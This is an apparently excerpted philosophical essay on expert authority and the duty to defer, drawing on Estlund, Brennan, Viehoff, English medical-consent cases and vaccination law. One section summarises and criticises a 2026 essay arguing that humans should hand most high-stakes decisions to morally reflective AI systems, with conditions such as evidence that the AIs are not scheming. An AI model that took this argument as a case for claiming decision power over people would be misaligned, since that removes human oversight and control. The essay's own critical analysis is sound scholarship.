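Estlund also thinks that knowledge matters to authority. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, since a coin flip gives no one more influence than anyone else. His model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a convicted man is innocent may not let him out, so the verdict binds even if it is wrong. It would not bind if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty and free the innocent. The verdict's authority therefore depends partly on the reliability of the procedure, but people with very different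 outlooks must also be able to recognize the procedure's merits. Estlund adds that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to such a procedure, it can have authority as though people had consented. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) similarly objects that the service conception cannot explain democratic authority wholly by the soundness of the decisions democracies tend to reach.

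Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), largely concedes that knowing better does not make anyone the boss, but replies that incompetence does not either. If jurors convicted a defendant on a whim, they would wrong him, and he would have no duty to submit to their verdict. Brennan thinks that voters who choose badly out of ignorance or prejudice likewise wrong the people who have to live with the result. Under his competence principle, people have a right to have high-stakes decisions about their lives, liberty and property made competently and in good faith.

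Brennan is right that leaving power with incompetent people can wrong those who have to live with their decisions. But his principle only disqualifies people. It could exclude a careless jury, but it doesn't determine which of several careful ones should sit, and it gives the most knowledgeable person in the country no special claim to power. It also applies only to decisions that people impose on others, so a man who manages his own pension incompetently does not violate anybody's right to competent government.

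Suppose we set aside the question of acceptability and ask only whether citizens would benefit from obeying experts. Viehoff argues that in politics they often would not. An expert's authority is supposed to compensate for a person's own unreliability, and it can do so only if he identifies the expert reliably enough for obeying to improve on his own judgement. Say that he is right 80% of the time by himself, a true expert is right 95% of the time, and a plausible impostor 60%. If he picks the true expert with probability *p*, his success rate from obeying is

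0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) = 0.60 + 0.35*p*.

This exceeds 0.80 only if *p* is greater than about 0.57. A person who could only guess between the two would be better off thinking for himself, even though one of them knows much more than he does.

In many fields, people can easily do better than guess at who the experts are. Viehoff cannot make shoes, for example, but he can tell whether they fit. But political decisions involve moral judgements about which goals matter and how to balance them, and he thinks people can assess someone's moral record only by using their own moral judgement. Citizens who disagree about morality will therefore tend to pick different experts. Each citizen might have good reason to follow some expert, but no single expert would have authority over most of them, as a government must.

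A society could avoid this by teaching everyone to obey whoever has some visible mark, such as a certain education, without explaining that the mark is a sign of expertise. Children benefit from their parents' judgement in this way, because they obey their parents simply for being their parents. Viehoff doubts that such an arrangement would last in politics. Power attracts people who would acquire the mark without the expertise, and citizens who did not know what the mark was for would not notice when it stopped indicating expertise.

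His argument is about the duty to obey experts simply because they are experts, so it does not rule out authority for experts who hold office. If an office already has authority because a society needs someone to coordinate it, voters have some reason to fill it with a reliable person. They may do so even when most of the people who will obey her cannot judge her reliability. Her authority comes from the office, so if the voters mistakenly elect someone worse, that person has the authority instead.

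### Handing decisions to machines

A machine could still come to exercise authority, without any right to rule based on its intelligence, if an institution that already had authority chose to use it. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about what happens when institutions do this on a large scale. "Algocracy" is his term for government in which algorithms collect and organize the information behind decisions and limit how people can respond. Drawing on Estlund's case against epistocracy, Danaher argues that public decisions need both good results and procedures that the people affected can understand and take part in, and that some systems are too opaque for this. He was not optimistic about resisting such systems or about making them tolerable through human review.

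Suppose a benefits office uses a system that never wrongly refuses a claim, but nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions. A claimant it refuses has received the right answer. Danaher objects that she has had no real chance to question it, and that other citizens cannot see whether they should trust the system. Opacity alone is not a decisive objection, since juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts either. But everyone can see how courts select jurors, what evidence jurors hear and how a defendant can answer it. An opaque system would need comparable safeguards, such as published tests and a working appeals process.

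A much more ambitious proposal appeared in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought in June 2026. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues on three grounds that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments for doing so.

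The first is virtue. Evolution did not aim at making people good, but developers can aim at making AI systems compassionate and honest, so he sees no comparable limit on how virtuous they could become. He says that current models already give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would. Those answers may be a poor guide to what the models would do with power. The second is intelligence, which he expects people to need for problems such as dividing up the resources of space and preventing small groups from using new technology to destroy a civilization. The third is speed, because rapid technological change may require decisions faster than any human can make them.

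Bentham's Bulldog does not propose handing over power to today's systems. He sets six conditions:

- Alignment: there must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from consistent good behaviour when they could misbehave or from research into their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs should want to find moral truths and should sometimes hold moral views that people don't. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to test this.
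- No lock-in: they must stay willing to revise their values.
- Coherence: their preferences must be stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current models.
- Intelligence: they should take over most decisions only once they are immensely superior to people.
- Testing: they should first do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising on the larger decisions.

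He also considers the charge that hand-off would disenfranchise humanity, and first answers that keeping humans in control might disenfranchise far more beings. If conscious digital minds are possible, they could eventually vastly outnumber people, and humans in control might ignore their interests. One of his preferred ways of handing over power is to give such minds political rights, so that they would come to make most decisions because there would be more of them. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens to the rest of space. Finally, he thinks it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, since we already elect representatives and don't let children vote. Even if disenfranchisement is a harm, he argues, preventing it could not justify the loss to billions of other beings for each person affected.

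The proposal about rights withstands Estlund's objection better than the rest of this answer. If digital minds were entitled to vote and outvoted everyone else, their authority would come from a democratic procedure rather than being inferred from their wisdom. But their wisdom would then be irrelevant to the argument. Digital minds with a claim to political rights would have it even if they were no cleverer than the average voter, and a brilliant system that was not conscious would gain nothing from the proposal. The proposal also needs some rule about who may create new voters and how many, since anyone able to copy a digital mind a million times could decide an election.

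The rest of the answer does rely on the AIs' better judgement, and it conflicts with Estlund's requirement. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject some of the AIs' most important recommendations, such as drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals. He treats this as a reason for hand-off, because people with a veto would block those recommendations. For Estlund, the same disagreement would undermine the AIs' claim to authority unless everyone who rejected the recommendations was crazy or vicious. Most people who doubt that wild animals have a claim on us, or that software could be conscious, are neither. The comparison with elected representatives does not help much, because voters choose their representatives and can dismiss them. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early hand-off reversible through a legal process, which brings it closer to representation, but he does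 not say that it must stay reversible.

The appeal to enormous stakes is harder to assess. If billions of minds would otherwise suffer, that might justify taking decisions away from the people about to cause the suffering. Brennan's principle would support this, since people who decided the fate of digital minds in ignorance would wrong them. But it would not follow that people had a duty to obey the AIs in general, just as someone who may break into a stranger's house to save a life does not gain authority over the stranger. The numbers are also very uncertain, since they rest on Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, which Bentham's Bulldog himself says one should not take too literally.

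Viehoff's argument raises a problem for the condition of philosophical aptitude. People can test whether a system runs a company well, because they can see the profits even if they could not have earned them themselves. They have no similar test for moral views that hardly anyone holds, and Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that will sometimes hold such views. A survey of philosophers would show whether they admired a system's arguments. But philosophers disagree about the questions Bentham's Bulldog most wants settled, including whether it is good to create additional happy people, so they might well admire different systems.

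Darwall's objection applies to the proposal in a more limited way. Excellent results from hand-off would not show that AIs already have a right to command, and people who declined to hand over power would not wrong the AIs merely by turning down a better decision-maker. But the essay mostly asks whether people *should* hand over power, and good results are the right kind of reason for creating an authority. A country can set up a central bank because it expects lower inflation, and officials then have duties under the law that created it. Darwall can let an adviser manage his own pension but not his neighbour's, so hand-off raises the question of who may create this authority for everyone.

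Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a superior AI with letting a rank amateur veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The amateur would make Carlsen play worse, but the game is his. It would be just as odd for him to insist on choosing her moves in a game of her own. She would win more often if she let him, but she does him no wrong by refusing. Many of the decisions in the essay differ from both games because they affect people, and perhaps other minds, who have no part in making them. If a human veto led to a disaster for them, the complaint would be theirs, and it would be about the harm, whether or not an AI had advised against the veto.

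## Refusing a cure that works

People who believe in a duty to defer often compare it with accepting medicine. If a man dies of blood poisoning with a course of antibiotics untouched in his drawer, most of us think he made a terrible mistake, and many would say he did something wrong. As an argument, the comparison looks like this:

1. It would be wrong to refuse a cure that is known to work.
2. A source that is right more often than you are cures error, as medicine cures disease.
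3. So it would be wrong to refuse to follow such a source.

Medical law and ethics give little support to the first premise, though it sounds like common sense. The second premise depends on how closely an adviser resembles a medicine.

### Plato's doctor

The oldest well-known version is in Plato's *Statesman* (*Politicus*). A visitor from Elea argues that a true ruler is someone who knows how to rule, whether he is rich or poor, whether or not he follows written laws, and whether or not his subjects are willing. He compares the ruler to a doctor, who is still a doctor when he cures people against their will. Later, he imagines a skilful doctor who forces a patient to do something beneficial that the written rules of medicine forbid. The visitor thinks it would be absurd to call this a medical error, and he takes the same view of a ruler who forces better laws on a city without persuading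 it first.

He is right that the physician has made no medical error. But a locksmith who lets himself into a stranger's house has made no error in locksmithing either, and he still has no right to be there. In the same way, a doctor's skill doesn't settle whether he may operate on a particular person.

In the same dialogue, Plato imagines people protesting that doctors save or maltreat whomever they wish. The citizens in the story respond by putting medicine under rules passed by an assembly. The visitor thinks this would ruin medicine, but he also accepts that cities without a truly knowledgeable ruler do best to keep strictly to their laws. In the *Laws*, a later dialogue, Plato contrasts doctors who only give orders to slaves with doctors who explain the illness to free patients and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees.

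The visitor uses medicine to defend compulsion in politics because he expects nobody to object to a doctor who compels a patient. In England today, a doctor who treated a competent adult against her will would commit a trespass and possibly a crime. Anyone who now argues from medicine to a duty of obedience has to account for this law.

### Two patients in the English courts

A patient is competent if they can understand, weigh and communicate a decision about treatment. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal that a competent patient may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", although the patient in that case received the treatment she had refused.

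Miss T was about twenty and 34 weeks pregnant. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. Her father had rejected the faith, and Miss T had never been baptised into it. Four days after a road accident, she was in hospital with severe pneumonia, in pain and taking the narcotic pethidine. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse that she did not want a transfusion, though no staff member had mentioned one. She went into labour that evening, travelled to the maternity unit with her mother, and refused again. She asked whether the doctors could use something else, such as sugar solutions. A doctor told her that other fluids existed, though they carried oxygen less well, and that Caesarean sections seldom made a transfusion necessary. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her.

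The baby was stillborn, and Miss T's condition worsened until she was sedated and on a ventilator. The consultant in charge would have given her blood at once if she had not refused it. Her father and her boyfriend went to court, and at half past one in the morning a judge declared that a transfusion would be lawful. After a full hearing the following day, he found that she had been competent and had made her own decision, but that her refusal had not covered an emergency in which her life might depend on blood. Her father had testified that she would rather have blood than die.

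The Court of Appeal upheld the result. Two of the three judges also thought there was ample evidence that the mother's influence had invalidated the refusal. The doctors could lawfully treat Miss T because she had made no valid refusal that applied to her situation. The effectiveness of blood did not by itself permit them to overrule her. Lord Donaldson said that doctors may not argue that a patient would have changed her mind if she had been able to, since this would deny her right to decide. They may only ask what her decision was meant to cover. But he also said that any doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life, which gives a judge who wants to save a patient considerable room to do so.

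The High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) concerned an unambiguous refusal of treatment. Ms B was 43 and had managed training at her workplace after a career in social work. In February 2001, bleeding in her spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down and left her unable to breathe without a ventilator. That spring she asked her doctors to turn it off. Two psychiatrists judged her competent in April but then changed their reports, and the hospital called off its preparations for turning off the ventilator, which had included three days for her to say goodbye to family and friends.

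In August, an independent psychiatrist found Ms B competent. The hospital accepted his opinion but continued to ventilate her. The doctors treating her liked and respected her and could not bring themselves to turn off the ventilator. One felt that she was being asked to kill Ms B. They offered instead to reduce the ventilator's support over about three weeks, although Ms B had less than a 1% chance of breathing unaided. Ms B refused because she expected to die slowly and painfully that way.

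The hospital argued in court that temporary factors, including her lack of experience of rehabilitation, had reduced Ms B's capacity. A spinal surgeon testified that he had known patients who, soon after their injuries, wanted to die but were later grateful that doctors had ignored their wishes. He thought Ms B might need up to two years' experience of rehabilitation and life outside hospital before she could make an informed decision. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected this as a test of competence, since it would mean that no patient could refuse rehabilitation until she had been through it.

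She ruled that Ms B had been competent since August and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. She awarded damages of £100, which Stauch describes as nominal in *Comment on Re B*. Ms B moved to a hospital willing to withdraw the ventilator and died there in April 2002.

Ms B accepted that the ventilator kept her alive, but she considered life on it worse than death, and her doctors disagreed. Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist who assessed her for the court, thought the doctors had concentrated on a decision they could not accept, when they should have begun with her ability to make it. The judge seems to have hoped that Ms B would reconsider, and told her, diffidently, that she would have a lot to offer the community if she did. But the judge also warned against "benevolent paternalism" and ruled in Ms B's favour.

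Stauch doubts that patients can really refuse life-saving treatment for no reason. The judge in Ms B's case repeated the rule that they can near the beginning of her judgment, but then examined Ms B's reasons at length, apparently as a condition of finding her competent. He suggests that in practice the law may not recognise patients as competent if they refuse life-saving treatment and give no reason.

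A court can listen to a patient's reasons without requiring them to be good. A judge can hardly find out whether someone can weigh information without hearing how she weighs it, and the judge in this case did not ask whether Ms B was right to find total dependence intolerable. But Stauch has a point, because Ms B was articulate, well informed and, in the judge's words, "an exceptionally impressive witness". A patient who just said "I don't want it" would have found it much harder to persuade the court. *Re T* also requires greater capacity for more serious decisions, so a refusal that may be fatal gets more scrutiny than a decision to accept the same treatment.

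Unlike Ms B, the patient in the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh* (2024) did not believe what her doctors told her about her condition. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who took part in the appeal, reproduces much of the judgment. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had an incurable mitochondrial disease. Her doctors told her she was close to death and proposed palliative care. She didn't believe them and wanted to try an experimental treatment in North America, saying she wanted to "die trying to live". Two psychiatrists thought she was competent, but five weeks before she died, the trial judge held that she could not weigh information she did not believe.

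The Court of Appeal set the ruling aside. It held that a patient's disbelief may be evidence, but not proof, that they cannot understand or weigh the information. *Capacity, insight and professional cultures*, published by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports that another judge took a similar view in 2025 of a man's supposed lack of "insight" into his impairments. Patients in England therefore do not lose the right to decide merely because they disbelieve a source that is very probably correct.

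### Unwise, wrong, or open to being overruled

"It would be wrong to refuse" could mean that refusing is unwise, that it breaches an obligation, or that other people may override the refusal. Suppose a man with an infected leg leaves his antibiotics in the drawer because he dislikes swallowing tablets. He is being unwise. It takes a further argument to show that he is breaching an obligation, and another to show that a nurse may hold him down and inject him.

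The court cases show that neither of these claims implies the other. Miss T did nothing wrong by saying she did not want blood, but the doctors could still lawfully give it to her. Ms B, a lifelong Christian, worried that withdrawing the ventilator might be wrong, because the dominant view in her church was that she should wait for God to heal her. The court did not have to decide whether her church was correct, because she would have had the same legal right to refuse even if it was.

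If the man's infection could spread to other people, or if he were refusing treatment for his child, someone else could have a complaint against him. If the refusal affects only him, any obligation to take the tablets would have to be one he owes to himself.

Kant made the best-known case for such duties in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that someone who kills himself to escape a painful condition uses himself merely as a means to his own comfort, and that a person's capacity to act morally is not his to throw away. Kant also condemned selling a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth, though he allowed the amputation of a diseased limb to save a life. A follower of Kant could extend the argument to the man with the infected leg, who is risking all his future choices and actions to avoid a minor unpleasantness.

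The extension has limits, because Kant did not think a likely benefit always settled the matter. He left open whether a person may be inoculated against smallpox, since inoculation in his day meant risking one's life in the hope of preserving it.

Someone who owes a duty to himself also seems able to release himself from it whenever he likes, as a creditor can cancel a debt. Kant noticed this problem and replied that a human being is both a creature with inclinations and a free moral agent. He cannot waive what he owes himself as a moral agent just because he is inclined to. This answer works only for people who accept Kant's division of the person, and others may conclude that the man with the tablets is merely imprudent.

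John Stuart Mill took something like the latter view in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that "duty to oneself", when it means more than prudence, means self-respect or self-development, and that nobody is accountable to others for either. Others may reason with a man, persuade him or beg him, but may not compel him for his own good.

Part of Mill's case was that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. This argument rests on reliability, so it would fail against a source that knew a person better than he knew himself. But Mill also had an argument that would apply even to an infallible source. He thought that choosing was valuable in itself, because people develop their judgement by using it and because a way of life can suit someone partly by being his own.

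Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may warn him but must then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think. The court saw Miss T much like the man who has not been warned. She had heard that a transfusion was unlikely and that other fluids were available, and nobody had told her that she might die, whereas Ms B knew exactly what would happen.

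Kant would say the man with the tablets does wrong by refusing treatment, and Mill would disagree, but neither would let the nurse inject him. Kant classed duties to oneself as duties of virtue, which nobody else may enforce.

### When a treatment works but may not be right for the patient

A treatment works if it achieves its medical purpose, but a patient may care about other things as well. Surgery for cancer of the larynx can leave the patient without a voice. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) compared surgery with radiation, which preserved normal or nearly normal speech but had a lower survival rate, 30 to 40 per cent at three years. They asked 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 executives) how they would trade length of life against their voices. About 20 per cent would have chosen radiation.

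Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in *Speech and Survival* that the 37 volunteers were healthy, so their answers might not apply to people with cancer. This was a fair criticism, but *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* later put similar choices to patients and again found that 20 per cent would give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their previous quality of life. In that study, 46 per cent of the health professionals believed that their patients would accept a shorter life to keep the larynx and their quality of life. The professionals knew far more about cancer than their patients did, but many seem to have misjudged what most patients wanted.

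An invented example shows what a patient has to decide. Suppose surgery gives her a 70% chance of survival without speech, and radiation gives her a 60% chance with speech. Let life with speech be worth 1, death 0 and life without speech *v*. The expected value of surgery is 0.7*v* and that of radiation is 0.6, so surgery is better for her if

*v* > 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

If she values life without speech at 0.9 of life with it, surgery is worth 0.63 and she should have the operation. If she values it at 0.8, surgery is worth 0.56 and she should choose radiation. Two patients with identical tumours could therefore be right to choose different treatments. Even if an infallible source on survival rates told both of them that surgery saves more lives, that would not settle which treatment either should have.

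The patient could be mistaken about *v*. The surgeon in Ms B's case testified that most ventilator-dependent patients took a very positive view of life, and people facing the loss of their voices may similarly underestimate how well they would adapt. Suppose a source correctly predicts that a patient who now says 0.8 will say 0.9 after a year without speech. She would be foolish to ignore this, because it might show that she has misjudged what that life would be like. But a singer might believe the prediction and still not want to become someone who no longer minds having lost her voice. Ms B gave a similar reason for refusing rehabilitation. It would have taught her to live with her disability, and she did not want that. The later valuation may not always be the one that counts, and better forecasting would not settle when it does.

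The same problem arises when software recommends treatments. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended treatments to cancer specialists. She argues that if such a system has fixed and hidden value judgements, it could bring back the paternalism that doctors have tried to leave behind. In the invented example, a program that ranked treatments by survival alone would put surgery first for every patient. A doctor reading the list might not notice that the ranking assumed a value of *v* above 0.86. McDougall prefers "value-flexible" systems, which respond to each patient's goals and could help doctors ask about them.

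The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused artificial intelligence in general with machine learning, and had overlooked how large amounts of data could make treatment more personal. He also accused her of failing to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. When a system recommends surgery, the doctor and patient can still decide on something else.

Di Nucci is right about this last distinction, which also separates a driver who consults a navigation app from one who lets it choose the road. But it protects a patient only if she knows what assumptions the advice is based on. If nobody tells her that the program's advice was based only on survival, she may mistake a view about the importance of speech for a medical fact. Personalisation helps only if it includes her values. A program that had complete data on a patient's tumour, but used the majority's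 preferences in place of her own, would have been wrong about roughly one in five of McNeil's volunteers.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute easier to test. They suggest that how Watson presents its results may affect how patients make decisions, while how it produces knowledge may affect their ability to act on those decisions. They also borrow a measure called value-congruence from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. Value-congruence is how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. If patients kept choosing surgery after seeing a program's ranking, whether they cared a great deal about speech or only a little, this would suggest that the program was steering them.

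Value-congruence is a sensible test for a single decision about treating the larynx. It would be much less useful if the program had also influenced what patients said mattered to them, because a perfect match between their choices and their stated values could then be a result of that influence.

### How an adviser differs from a cure

After a course of antibiotics removes an infection, the patient needs no further treatment. A source that corrects someone's mistakes gives her the right answers but may leave the cause of the mistakes in place, so they may return if she stops consulting it. In this respect a reliable adviser is more like Ms B's ventilator, which breathed for her without restoring her ability to breathe on her own. A person may have excellent reasons to accept that kind of help, but those reasons have to justify years of dependence as well as the immediate benefit.

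A patient who agrees to an ordinary cure, such as having her appendix out, has not agreed to her surgeon's next ten proposals, but someone who commits to following an adviser on whatever comes up accepts answers to questions she has not yet thought of. Even Mill thought that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the seller would use his freedom once to give up all later use of it. Adopting an adviser is far less drastic if the person can drop it at any time, but the promise of a cure gives her no reason to make the arrangement permanent.

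Patients can often see that a cure has worked without any medical training, because the fever goes down or the leg heals. Some advice is just as easy to check. A driver following directions knows when she has arrived. But if she leaves her job on an adviser's recommendation, she will never see the life she would have had by staying. Some medical treatments have the same problem. A man who takes statins to lower his cholesterol and never has a heart attack cannot know whether he would have had one without them. He relies on trials that compared thousands of people who took the drug with thousands who did not, and on general agreement that heart attacks are bad. For advice about which career or marriage to choose, there is often no comparable trial and no agreement about what counts as success.

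The most important difference is that antibiotics do not alter the patient's judgement, so she can decide afterwards whether the treatment was worth having by much the same standards as before. A few drugs can distort that judgement. High doses of steroids, for example, sometimes make patients euphoric, so a patient's report that he has never felt better is poor evidence that the drug is treating his illness. A standing adviser can cause a similar problem. Suppose a woman consults one for ten years about her work, money and friends, and gradually comes to care about the things it recommends. If she then says it has served her well, she is judging it partly by standards she learned from it.

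Her standards may have improved. Good teachers also change how their pupils judge them, and nobody thinks this makes teaching bad. But a good teacher tries to leave pupils able to find fault with what they have learned, and one can check whether they do. An adviser that only supplies answers might not leave people with this ability, and evidence that people who work with automated help lose skills supports the worry.

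*Re T* contains a useful test, although the judges were thinking of parents, spouses and religious advisers. Lord Donaldson said that the strength of persuasion does not matter unless the patient "can no longer think and decide" for herself. He added that people who are tired, in pain or depressed resist influence less well, and that a close relationship can make persuasion more powerful. Lord Justice Staughton pointed out that every decision results from some influence, and admitted that he could not say precisely when influence becomes excessive.

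The test is the same whether or not the persuader is right. If blood transfusions were a sin, Miss T's mother would have given her correct advice, but the judges who thought that the mother had overborne her daughter's will would have had the same grounds for setting the refusal aside.

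## When refusing harms someone else

The man who left his antibiotics in the drawer risked only his own health. Suppose another man has infectious tuberculosis and shares a flat with a friend whose cancer treatment has weakened her immune system. If he leaves his antibiotics in the drawer, she may catch the disease and die. He has an obligation to her either to take them or to keep away. The tablets work equally well in both cases, so their effectiveness can't explain why only the second man clearly has an obligation.

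### The duty to be vaccinated

Vaccination is a harder case, because a healthy person who skips a measles vaccine will probably infect nobody. Vaccination benefits others largely through herd immunity, which exists when so many people are immune that a disease can hardly spread. Reaching it typically takes a vaccination rate of 90 to 95%. Herd immunity protects babies who are too young for the vaccine, people who can't have it because of allergies or weak immune systems, and people for whom it doesn't work. But one person's choice makes no noticeable difference to the rate, which raises the question of whether anyone could have a duty to make so small a contribution (The Conversation, 2021).

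Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, argue that people do have this duty. They first derive it from two general moral theories, and then offer a further argument for people who accept neither. This one uses Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and has to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. It extends this duty of easy rescue to a whole population:

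1. Someone who can prevent serious harm to others at a small cost to herself ought to do so.
2. A population that can achieve herd immunity at a small cost to each member likewise ought to do so.
3. The members of a group with such a duty should each bear a fair share of the burden.
4. So everyone who can safely have the vaccine ought to have it.

The appeal to fairness is meant to explain why people must contribute even when each contribution makes almost no difference. A state would hardly notice the loss of one person's taxes, but we still expect everyone to pay. Giubilini and his colleagues distinguish this from the complaint that unvaccinated people are free-riding on everyone else. If a town has herd immunity against measles but not against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, nobody there can free-ride on herd immunity against HPV. Their argument still gives people a duty to have both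 vaccines, because the town ought to achieve both kinds of immunity.

The argument is weakest where hardly anyone else gets vaccinated. Giubilini and colleagues admit that fairness then supports at most a weak duty, and rely instead on the risk that an unvaccinated person will infect somebody. For illustration, they put this risk at 0.1%. About 0.2% of people who catch measles die of it, so the unvaccinated person's chance of killing someone would be about 1 in 500,000, ignoring further infections. Drivers impose risks of that size on others, and few of us think they are doing wrong. Refusing a vaccine seems worse mainly because vaccination is such a small burden and usually benefits the person who has it.

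Some people object that nobody can have a duty to let a substance into her body. Giubilini and his co-authors reply that a right to bodily integrity protects its holder from interference by others but doesn't settle what she ought to do. Similarly, someone may have a right to make a cruel remark at a funeral and still do wrong by making it. The Inquirer's *The moral obligation to get vaccinated* (2021) quotes a more radical claim by the researcher Michael Kowalik, that a person's autonomy over what she is made of has "absolute normative priority" over reducing risks to life. If that were true, a person could blamelessly refuse a harmless pill that would end an epidemic. More plausibly, duties involving one's body need a stronger justification than duties involving one's money.

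The duty doesn't apply to people for whom vaccination is dangerous, because rescue would no longer be easy. The paper also suggests that people with deep religious objections or severe anxiety about side effects should contribute to public health in some other way if vaccination would be too great a burden for them, as pacifists may do other work instead of military service. Giubilini is stricter about enforcement in *The Ethics of Vaccination*, where he defends compulsory vaccination without exemptions for conscience.

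The argument also doesn't apply to tetanus, which people catch through wounds and not from each other. The tetanus vaccine works very well, and an adult who refuses it may be foolish, but she doesn't put anyone else at risk of infection.

### Jacobson and Vavřička

In February 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's board of health ordered all residents who had not been successfully vaccinated in the past five years to get vaccinated for free. Henning Jacobson refused, and offered to prove that an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill. The trial court excluded his evidence, fined him five dollars and ordered him into custody until he paid.

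In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine. Justice Harlan wrote that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, and that liberty does not include a right to act regardless of the injury to others. He thought the legislature had to choose between the medical theories, and he did not claim to have settled whether vaccination worked. He quoted a New York court's view that legislatures may act on common beliefs that could turn out to be wrong. So Jacobson's legal duty, like a driver's duty to keep to a speed limit, came from a law made by people with the authority to make it.

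The ruling covered only an adult whom the U.S. Supreme Court called "a fit subject of vaccination", and left room to protect someone whom the vaccine would seriously injure. Harlan also said that judges should strike down a health law with "no real or substantial relation" to health, and could stop officials from enforcing a valid one arbitrarily. The penalty was a fine, so the Court did not have to decide whether officials could vaccinate Jacobson by force. Harlan might have allowed it, since he compared vaccination with military conscription, which a state may enforce physically.

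The Czech authorities fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for refusing to have his two teenage children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. Other families complained that nursery schools had turned away their unvaccinated children. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by sixteen votes to one that the Czech system did not violate the right to respect for private life. It held that everyone else should accept the minimal risk of vaccination out of solidarity with the most vulnerable. It also noted that the fine was moderate, that the authorities monitored vaccine safety and allowed exemptions, and that unvaccinated children could still attend primary school.

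Czech law did not allow anyone to vaccinate a child by force, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finds that a statutory vaccination duty did not breach* lists this among the Court's reasons. The judgment therefore gives little support to a state that wants to use force. Critics have objected even to the milder penalties, such as keeping unvaccinated children out of nursery. According to *Mandatory vaccination and the infringement of children's article 8 rights*, the system infringes children's own rights because of what their parents failed to do.

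The Czech duty to vaccinate children covers nine diseases, including tetanus (Walder Wyss, *Case of Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic*, 2021). Solidarity can't justify requiring the tetanus vaccine, because tetanus doesn't spread from person to person. That requirement depends instead on the European Court of Human Rights' other argument, that the policy served the children's own best interests.

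### Refusing on a child's behalf

A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, but she may not refuse one for her four-year-old. English courts regularly authorise transfusions for children against their parents' wishes. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the best-known statement of the reason in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a girl distributing religious magazines in the street. The Court said that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves", but may not make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose.

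A blood transfusion works as well for the mother as for her child, but when she refuses one for herself, she is deciding about her own life according to her own faith. Her child has no settled faith yet, and if he dies at four he will never get the chance to accept or reject hers. Parents have authority over a child's medical treatment for the child's sake, so using it to let him die of something curable defeats its purpose.

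Older children complicate this because they may refuse treatment themselves. In the English case *Re E*, a fifteen-year-old with leukaemia shared his parents' faith and refused blood transfusions. The judge thought he was intelligent but did not believe he fully understood what his death would involve, and authorised the transfusions. The boy kept his faith, refused blood once he was eighteen, and died. Transfusions were as effective as before, but as an adult he was entitled to refuse them.

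Courts do not always override a parent's refusal of effective treatment either. In 1996, the Court of Appeal let a mother refuse a liver transplant for her baby son, although his doctors agreed it was in his interests and that he would die without it. The judges gave weight to the burden of the treatment and to the years of devoted care he would need from a mother who opposed the transplant. They were right to consider more than the chance of survival, as a patient may when choosing between surgery and radiation, though many commentators think they deferred too much to the mother.

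Vaccination can set a child's interests against other people's. Chickenpox is usually mild in healthy children, so Giubilini and his co-authors accept that it might be better for a particular child to risk the disease than the vaccine's rare side effects. His parents would then have a duty to protect him and a conflicting duty to protect others. Giubilini and his co-authors don't try to prove that the duty to others is stronger, but they think it plausibly is in at least some cases.

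### A doctor's duty to use a better tool

If a patient or her doctor ignores an accurate diagnostic program, the consequences fall mainly on the patient. The doctor has agreed to look after her, so the program can create a duty for the doctor that it doesn't create for the patient.

The standard legal case about neglecting a better tool is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Learned Hand and two colleagues decided in a US federal appeals court. In March 1928, the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. One evening a radio forecast predicted strong winds, but the only radios on the tugs were the captains' own sets, which were not working. Around midnight the tugs passed a breakwater where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day and two of the barges sank. Four other tows had already taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast.

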